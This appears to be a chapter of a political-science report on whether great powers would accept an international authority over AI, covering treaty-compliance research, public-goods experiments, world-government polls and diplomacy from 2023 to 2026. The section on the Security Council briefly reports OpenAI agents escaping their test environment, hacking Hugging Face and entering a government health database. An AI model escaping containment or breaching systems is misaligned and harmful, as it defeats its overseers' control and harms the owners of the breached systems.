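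In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone had already tested part of this idea with the IMF's records of loan conditions. American influence limited the conditions, but only for countries that were important to the United States and in enough trouble to ask for its help. With ordinary borrowers, the IMF had broad authority to decide for itself.

Easy terms for an important country might not reflect American influence, because the IMF would want to prevent a collapse that damaged other economies whatever Washington thought. The Security Council studies are stronger on this point, because winning a rotating seat does not make a country's collapse any more dangerous. Pressure can also come from American companies rather than the government. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, find that IMF programmes tend to contain more conditions on finance and debt when American financial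 firms lobby narrowly on banking issues.

If Stone is right, an institution can treat most states impartially for years and still give way to its leading member in the few cases that matter most to that member. An average over all its decisions would make it look independent. An authority over a dangerous technology would exist mainly to handle those few cases.

### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the willing?

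Governments obey most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars have concluded that treaties need little enforcement to work. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states often keep agreements because the agreements require little of them. For example, neither superpower much wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so their compliance with the 1971 treaty against it is not very impressive. States have more to gain from cheating on a treaty that requires more of them, so such a treaty needs stronger enforcement.

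Even a demanding treaty is hard to evaluate, because states choose whether to sign it. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing their health with that of the others reveals little about the drug. Social scientists call this the selection problem.

Researchers have argued most closely about whether signing a treaty changes what governments do in the case of Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, in which governments promise not to restrict ordinary payments to foreigners. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than otherwise similar non-signatories. Using the same data, on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, von Stein found that governments changed their behaviour before they signed,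 with the share imposing restrictions falling from 70% to 31% starting about four years before signing. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

Von Stein's model jointly estimates how likely a state is to sign the treaty and how likely it is to restrict payments. States that were more willing to sign than their measured circumstances predicted also restricted payments less than predicted. Something unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets, could explain both. Once the model accounts for this, the treaty itself seems to have little effect.

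In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still hold them to their commitments when circumstances change. Governments may also improve their behaviour before signing because they plan to sign. They found a technical error in the new model and showed that much of the difference between the two results came from different ways of controlling for time. They then compared new signatories with non-signatories that had behaved the same way over the previous four years.

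| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
| --- | --- |
| All signatories and non-signatories, unadjusted | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons, adjusting for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, also allowing for unmeasured differences | Up to 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

The matched estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 4 to 43 points, because fewer than 50 signatories had a usable match. Matching also cannot adjust for unmeasured factors, although Simmons and Hopkins used signs of a government's intentions, such as openness to foreign capital. The treaty probably had some effect, but these data are not enough to show whether it was large or small. The rule also concerns foreign payments, which few governments would regard as vital to their survival.

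Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. States that sign human rights treaties tend to commit more abuses than states that do not. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu, whose research Washington Monthly describes, argues that this is probably because of which states sign, not because the treaties lead to more abuse.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The most careful is a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing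 nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about 11% of members and 50% of non-members would pursue them at some point.

A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, so Fuhrmann and Lupu may have matched some states that wanted them with others that did not. According to CSIS, such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Few states have tried to build nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so small changes in the data can also affect the result.

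Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that arms control can work on states that the treaty forbids to have nuclear weapons. It doesn't show whether a treaty could restrain the five states that this one exempts.

### Which treaties work, and whether enforcement helps

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to combine all the statistical research on treaties between more than two countries. They found 224 studies, 82 of which reported enough detail for a joint analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance had measurable success. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that in all other fields, including security, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency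 made no measurable difference.

The finding on enforcement fits the realist view that promises have little effect unless they are enforced. It also suggests that penalties short of war can work, which weakens the coercion claim, at least for the average state. But selection could also explain the finding, if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Fearon's warning about negotiations also applies, since governments may bargain seriously only where enforcement looks possible.

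The synthesis is also limited to 53 of more than 250,000 existing treaties, as Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus. To compare very different studies, Hoffman and his colleagues converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty, so a small effect in a large dataset can score as high as a large effect in a small one. The result on oversight also averages subjects as different as children's rights and security. It is weak evidence against weapons inspection, because nobody can punish cheating they have not detected.

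Signing a treaty had a larger measured effect than ratifying it, and its entry into force had no measured effect, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman infers that governments change more through negotiating and signing than through legal obligation. The same pattern would appear if governments signed after deciding to change course.

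### How long international organisations last

Realists expect institutions to fade when they no longer suit powerful states. Most other theories expect them to last, partly because building new ones is hard. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Security organisations died more often than average, usually in periods of upheaval, and states tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to die, as were organisations with worldwide membership or a broad range of tasks.

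These patterns are discouraging for an authority that a few leading states might set up to control one technology for the sake of security, though its technical work might help it survive. Major organisations survive more often, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 that have died since 1815.

International organisations can also survive while doing little. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of the international economic organisations she studied were really functioning, and called many of the others "zombies". The UN committee of military chiefs that in 1948 gave up planning a UN force still meets.

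Members can also leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, count more than 400 announced withdrawals between 1913 and 2022. About one in six preceded the organisation's death. In their data, which run to 2014, a single member's exit had no measurable effect on the risk of death, but the risk rose as a larger share of members left. The League of Nations shrank from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved.

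An organisation was more likely to survive if the state that left was the strongest in its region. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members reform the organisation to win that state back, and many such states return, sometimes with little changed. But powerful states may also be more willing to leave organisations that are already robust, in which case their exit does not cause the survival.

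They also cite a 2021 study by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, which found that organisations with more authority suffer more withdrawals. This supports part of the dilemma that the realist claims pose together, since an institution with more power over its members seems to have more trouble keeping them.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. Both exits took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, including the framework convention on climate change.

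The number 66 makes the retreat look larger than it was, because many of these bodies are small or belong to bigger organisations. The United States had left UNESCO twice before, in 1984 and 2018, and returned both times. The WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget by about a fifth. Its other members agreed to pay higher dues, and in May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. So far this fits the older pattern, in which an organisation adapts to a powerful member's exit, but the full effects may take years to appear.

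The withdrawals count against a simple version of the capture claim, because a government has little reason to leave an institution that reliably serves it. They fit a subtler version better, since the United States kept its veto in the Security Council and its large share of votes in the IMF but left the WHO, where it had one vote like every other member. However, the January 2026 order did not withdraw the country from the UN agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications, where it has no special voting rights either. An organisation's usefulness may therefore matter as much as who controls it.

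The main lesson for the consent claim is that a great power can easily withdraw its consent. The United States left the WHO and UNESCO even though neither can overrule it on its security. The known consequences of leaving are modest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite a study which found that states that quit treaties gain a reputation for inconsistency, and that other states then ratify fewer treaties with them.

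### An authority with no precedent

None of these datasets contains an institution that could overrule a great power on its own security, because no such institution has existed, so researchers cannot compare great powers inside one with great powers outside. They could extrapolate from the trend that links more authority to more withdrawals, but it might not continue. An authority strong enough to stop members from leaving would lose none of them, and members might choose to stay in one that removed a danger they feared. Great powers are also so few that an average over 133 or 197 countries mostly describes states that are much less able to refuse.

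Past refusals can establish little about whether the great powers would accept such an authority, because only one serious offer is on record, the American plan of 1946. If each offer has the same independent chance of success, that single failure puts the upper limit on the chance at 95%, with 95% confidence. If governments had made 20 serious offers under similar conditions, and at least one indispensable power had refused each time, the upper limit would be about 14%.

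## What experiments and opinion surveys show about support for a central authority

Where history offers no precedent, researchers can create a small authority in a laboratory and see who joins it, or ask voters whether they want one. Assigning people at random to different rules or questions avoids much of the selection problem in treaty data. But students playing for a few euros are very different from governments.

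### Moving to a group that can punish

In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach divided 84 people into groups of 12 and let each person choose between two communities at the start of every round. In both, members received 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. In one community, members could then pay a token to reduce another member's total by three tokens or raise it by one.

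Suppose all 12 people are in the same community. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. Someone who keeps all 20 while the other 11 contribute gets about 49. But if the others spend a total of six tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with about 31, slightly less than the 32 from contributing.

At first only 37% of participants chose the community with punishment, and they earned less than those who avoided it. By the last of the 30 rounds, 93% chose it. Its members contributed 19 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3 in the other community, and earned 51 tokens a round, compared with 42. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities and fully reproduced the result in five of them. In Oxford and Warsaw, people contributed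 more under punishment but did not earn significantly more, and in Oxford only 64% chose the community with punishment in the last round.

Rousseau thought that princes would keep a federation once they had experienced its benefits, and most of these players behaved as he expected. But the players could see how both communities were doing before they chose, and could leave after one bad round. A state cannot see how well an authority over weapons works before joining it, and a rival may be ahead by the time it leaves.

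Punishment by fellow members is also more like sanctions between states than like policing. A known problem is that some people punish those who cooperate. The economist Ernst Fehr reports an experiment in which such punishment almost disappeared when judges made the decisions. That is a point in favour of a central authority, at least while no player is strong enough to pressure the judges.

### Who joins when others can stay out

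A state may prefer to let others create an authority while it stays outside and benefits. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested this with groups of four people. Of their 164 participants, 88 played a version in which they could create an organisation that made its members contribute everything they had. Players first said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then voted on whether to create the organisation, and a single "no" stopped it. Anyone who stayed out could contribute nothing and still share the benefits.

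Each player had 20 points, and in one treatment every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Members of the organisation also split its running cost of 2 points. The table shows the case in which outsiders contribute nothing. Without an organisation, selfish players would contribute nothing and earn 20 points each.

| Players willing to join | Each member would earn | Each outsider would earn | How often they created the organisation |
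| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | No outsiders | 69% |

Three selfish players should accept the organisation, because each would get 23.3 with it and 20 without it. Scott Barrett's model of environmental treaties also predicts a small club of this kind. However, most groups of three refused, apparently because the outsider would have gained much more. Each member would have gained 3.3 and the outsider 24. Under Grieco's formula for relative gains, a player refuses those terms if k, the weight they put on the gap between the two gains, is above about 0.16.

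In a second treatment, with a higher return of 0.65 points, groups of four created the organisation 91% of the time, but groups of two or three still created it less than 40% of the time. Across all rounds, players created one 43% of the time with the lower return and 61% with the higher, and both rates rose with experience.

The result only partly supports realists. People readily accepted binding rules when everyone else did too, which counts against the idea that nobody gives up freedom of action voluntarily. But they turned down profitable deals because an outsider would gain more, even though the outsider could not attack them. If resentment alone can lead students to refuse such deals, a government that also fears an outsider's growing strength has more reason to refuse. An AI authority without either the United States or China might therefore struggle to recruit other countries, even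 if they would gain by joining.

### Unequal players

Unlike states, those four players started out equal. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave 240 German students €40 each and put them in groups of six. If a group invested less than €120 over ten rounds, its members had a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left.

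A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it made three players invest €12 each and the other three nothing, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" with €40. If everyone then stopped investing, a poor player would finish with €14 on average and a rich player with €20. If everyone instead split the remaining cost equally, a poor player would finish with €14 and a rich player with €26, so only the rich could expect to gain.

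Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. When players could announce non-binding plans, seven equal and six unequal groups succeeded. Ten groups of each kind are too few to measure these differences well. A clearer finding is that rich players in successful groups invested more in the first free round, an average of €3.17 compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of poor players agreed that the rich should pay more, compared with 62% of rich players.

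The Baruch Plan had the opposite order, with the strongest country making its main concession last. But giving up money early is safer than giving up weapons early, because a rich player who paid first in the experiment risked only a few euros, which no one could use to threaten anyone.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked whether fear of a disaster is enough to make people cooperate. They put 400 students in groups of ten and let each student buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

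Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to avoid disaster. A player's fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and, if the others bought theirs, saved that player €15. Other groups knew only that the required number was somewhere between 100 and 200. Above 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. This uncertainty turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and returned only €0.20 to the buyer, although it was worth €2 to the group.

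When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, but none of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold did. The groups with an uncertain threshold pledged about 157 chips on average and bought about 78. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same effect. When players knew the threshold but could lose anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded, because even the smallest loss was worth paying €6 to avoid.

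Frontier AI is more like the uncertain version, because governments do not know how capable a system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, and some officials may doubt that such a point exists. Agreement that a disaster would be terrible may do little to help a treaty if each government thinks that one more increase in capability is probably safe.

Better science might help, but it would have to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% invested at least $120. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised that figure only to 40%. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the figure to 70%, though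 with ten groups in each version the increase could be chance. Even with the more precise warning, only 20% of groups invested the $132 that would have removed all risk.

### What people say about a world government

Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. They randomly varied how they described a world government and asked each person how strongly they supported or opposed it. In the "global issues" version, the world government would have "the right and the power" to deal with issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and would leave everything else to national governments.

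| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Support also reached 72% for a democratic world government focused on Covid-19, with countries weighted equally. Of the proposals in the survey, this was the closest to an authority over a single danger, but Ghassim and Pauli tested it in only ten countries, not including the United States, China, Russia or India.

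The United States was the only country where most respondents opposed every version of world government described to them. Opposition was 70% when the description gave no details and 55% when it specified a democratic government limited to global issues. Support for the more detailed version was about 71% in China and 56% in Russia. More than half of the Chinese supporters chose "somewhat support", and only 6% of Chinese respondents supported it strongly.

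In the American survey, 31% of the 1,063 people surveyed skipped the question, so probably fewer than 200 answered about each version. The margin of error is therefore about seven points, so it is unclear whether a majority really opposed the fuller version. Both the American and the Chinese surveys date from 2019, before the pandemic and the recent growth of AI.

Ghassim and Pauli also found less support in more powerful countries after allowing for population, wealth and political freedom. Realists would expect this, since people in strong countries have more influence to lose. But with only 17 countries, it is hard to separate the effects of four traits that tend to go together, and China scored higher than the United States on their measure of power.

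Support depends heavily on wording. Ghassim and Pauli note that other surveys found majorities of Americans in favor of a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems. WFM Canada's *International Poll* likewise reports broad support for binding global decisions over voluntary agreements, though the group campaigns for world federation. People may like the idea of solving global problems together but dislike the word "government". They may also have thought little about either. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports a related survey, which found that most people do not regard the way the world is now run as highly undemocratic. Many who approve of a democratic world government when someone describes it may therefore feel no urgent need for one.

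### Polls and games about AI

An international agency for AI would be a much smaller step than a world government, and Americans seem more willing to accept one. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave a sample of Americans arguments for and against several AI policies. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats then favoured an international agency to set standards for large AI projects and inspect them. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and opinion may have changed. Support might also fall if people learned that Chinese officials could be among those inspecting American laboratories.

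Role-playing games come closer to the choices that governments face. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. Its organisers reported in 2024 that, across 43 games, AI races made the imagined world less stable and good endings almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. This is weak evidence about real states, because the organisers relied on facilitators' impressions, had no comparison group, and wrote the rules that decided where racing led.

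### Why governments may behave differently

In every laboratory game, the experimenters are already an authority above the players. They hold the money, enforce the rules and carry out the punishments. A player who loses tokens cannot seize the pot, threaten the experimenters or leave with an army. These studies therefore cannot test the coercion claim, because punishment is guaranteed to work and the experimenters measure whether people will accept it. In Gürerk's game, each token spent on punishment took three from the offender, whereas punishing a nuclear power might harm the punishers as much as the offender.

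The players also had reliable information. In the games with several rounds, they saw what everyone had contributed, so no one could build up a secret lead. Real rivals seldom disclose this much to each other.

The capture claim would be easier to study this way than the coercion claim. Researchers could give one player extra votes, or the right to choose the judge, and see whether that player bent the rules and whether the others still joined. The organisation in Kosfeld's experiment treated all its members alike, and each willing player had the same power to block it, so its success is weak evidence about a body whose strongest member expects special treatment.

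Experiments are most relevant to the consent claim, but they test only part of it. They show that self-interested people will often agree to be bound by an authority if others are bound too, so a general human dislike of authority cannot explain why great powers refuse. Structural realists attribute the refusal to fear of being destroyed by a rival, and no ethical experiment can expose participants to that threat.

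Surveys test whether voters are an obstacle, which matters more in some countries than in others. The Chinese government does not need voters' approval to sign or reject a treaty, so 71% support is weak evidence of what it would do. In the United States, a minority of determined voters in enough states could persuade just over a third of the Senate to block a treaty that most Americans mildly favour. People may also support a principle but not the sacrifices it requires, as the American polls on atomic weapons in 1945 suggest.

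## How governments have responded to calls for an international AI authority

No government has yet had to accept or reject a treaty creating an international authority over AI. But since 2023 governments have signed or refused weaker texts. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 states called for an institution that could help verify what AI developers do. Refusals by the leading powers are especially good evidence on the consent claim, because a state that turns down a body with no binding powers would probably turn down one that could overrule it.

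### Summits and panels, 2023 to early 2026

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety plans, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

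The United Nations moved more slowly. It set up a 39-member advisory body in 2023, which published seven recommendations the following year but did not propose an international agency at that stage. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a regular "global dialogue" on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence but cannot prescribe policy. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China and Russia, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The first full dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026.

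Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He said much the same at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

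On 21 September 2026, just before world leaders spoke at the General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatures, from 20 states and the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) signed, nor did Japan or India.

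The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the appeal as a demand for binding safety measures. That is a fair description of what it asks of companies, but the proposed institution would have no stated power to give governments orders. Even the states most in favour of an institution have therefore not asked for one that could bind the great powers. These states also have little frontier AI of their own to restrict, so their support is weak evidence of what the leading AI states would accept.

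Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear AI to those who warn about global warming, and said he would not stifle AI's growth.

### The Security Council on 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, as president of the Security Council that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got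 into a government health statistics database.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two leading American developers, asked the Council for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

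Kratsios accepted international dialogue but said that it must not "drift" towards global governance. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that each country's own representatives should make its laws on AI. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That is a sensible reason both to wait before regulating and to support a panel of scientists who study the technology. The United States had voted against appointing such a panel.

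China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He called for a global system of governance as soon as possible, according to the Russian technology site CNews, and said it should rest on consensus. He also criticized "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* interprets this as aimed at the United States. He wanted countries to share technology and support open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Requiring consensus limits China's offer, because any state could then block a decision, much as a permanent member of the Council can.

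### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists two results on AI: a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The two conflict less than they seem to, since a communication channel between two governments puts no authority above either of them.

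Trump gave the American lead, which he put at a year or more, as his reason for going no further: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The channel still lacked important details in November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would answer at each end. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this does not appear in any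 written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agreement Bessent described resembles a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries' data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the restrictions, and said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Cold War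 governments similarly managed the risk of accidental war while they kept building weapons.

### China's organisation and other initiatives

China has been building its own institution. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, which also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organisation's aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not include inspecting or penalising members. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars and criticised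 governments that stretch the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The organisation gives China a leading role and poorer members some access to technology, but requires China to give up very little.

The American alternative is domestic and voluntary. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. So although Trump has called the danger to humanity a hoax, his government accepts that AI needs some checks and objects mainly to letting anyone outside the country impose them.

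Britain did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, but the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global principles. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named this goal the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either country could block stronger terms.

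Governments have gone a little further on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules and gave experts two years to write them. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that the United States had wanted to spend five years working toward a non-binding text, that Russia also resisted binding rules, and that the conference had not decided whether the result would be binding. The great powers have therefore agreed to negotiate without committing to accept the outcome.

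### Five explanations

Realism can explain this behaviour in two ways. A state may refuse limits because it fears falling behind, or because it is ahead and wants to stay there. The main other explanations are commercial interests, ideology and which party is in power.

| Explanation | What it predicts for the United States | What it predicts for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of falling behind | It would accept limits if it could verify that China kept them | The same |
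| Wish to keep the lead | It refuses limits even if both sides can verify them | As the follower, it wants limits on the leader and a share of the technology, but no limits that would keep it second |
| Commercial interests | It opposes costly rules and tries to sell AI everywhere, including China | It promotes rules that help its own companies to sell abroad |
| Ideology | It rejects international bodies in every field, even powerless ones | It accepts international bodies that leave each state in charge of its own affairs |
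| Party in power | Its policy changes with the president | No change, because one party rules |

Trump's statements suggest that he mainly wants to keep the American lead in AI. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If his main worry were Chinese cheating, he and Kratsios might be expected to complain that nobody could verify a deal, but their best-known objections that month were to global control itself. Still, the wish to lead and the fear of cheating are hard to separate as long as no one has offered the United States a deal that it could verify. Trump also said in his General Assembly speech that whoever wins in AI simply "wins", and a leader who believes that has reason both to enjoy being ahead and to fear losing the lead.

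A state that leads in a technology does not always refuse international control. In 1946 the United States proposed it for atomic energy, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, turned it down. Like China's proposal today, the American plan suited the state that made it. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the end of the process, and China now asks for open technology and an end to monopoly, which would help it catch up. Carr would have expected both governments to describe their proposals as good for mankind.

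Commercial interests explain part of the American position. The government wants other countries to build their AI systems on American technology, and Kratsios urged them to do so in New Delhi, as New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports. But the government also restricts chip exports to China, which it would not do to such a large market if it cared mainly about sales. American industry is also divided. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down, while Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. The administration had also stalled the release of one of Anthropic's models, so it does not always do what the leading developers want.

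Ideology better explains the American vote against the UN's scientific panel. The panel can only write reports, which threaten neither the American lead nor anyone's profits, and most American allies voted for it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with concern about climate change. The American withdrawals from the World Health Organization and dozens of other bodies show the same hostility in fields where the United States has no technological lead to protect. The United States may have opposed the panel early because its findings could later justify binding rules, but that would not explain the withdrawal from the World Health Organization.

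The party in power affects which declarations the United States signs. Biden's government signed the one at Bletchley Park, and Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris 15 months later, although the balance of power between the United States and China had hardly changed. The two presidents look more alike on matters closer to security. Biden's government introduced the broad controls on chip exports in 2022, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it signed in 2024, exempts activities that protect national security. Neither president has offered to put American frontier AI under an outside body. A future Democratic president might join the UN panel's supporters and sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, but nothing in the record suggests that a change of party alone would lead the United States to accept a binding authority.

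### Why China calls for cooperation but did not sign

China's missing signature is by itself weak evidence that it opposes international rules, because Britain and France did not sign either and both want such rules. The French foreign minister told the Security Council that states should regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Governments sometimes decline to sign because they prefer their own initiative, and China had founded a rival organisation two months earlier.

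The Finnish and Norwegian call proposes giving independent evaluators enough access to companies to assess their models, and creating an institution that enables verification. China's published aims for its own organisation include neither. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control would predict this if Chinese leaders fear that inspections would show the United States how advanced China's laboratories are. A country that is behind may also be cautious because a limit on the most capable models could prevent it from catching up. Either motive could lead a government to support common principles and shared technology but avoid inspection.

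China may also be unwilling to go first. If it sees the race as a stag hunt, it would accept real limits once it trusted the United States to accept them too. Nobody can test this while the United States refuses, and in the meantime China can recommend cooperation with little risk of having to accept limits itself. China's response to an American offer of mutual inspection would reveal much more about its intentions than another speech. It might prove as reluctant as the United States, just as the Soviet Union called for disarmament but was reluctant to admit inspectors.

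### Is the race a choice?

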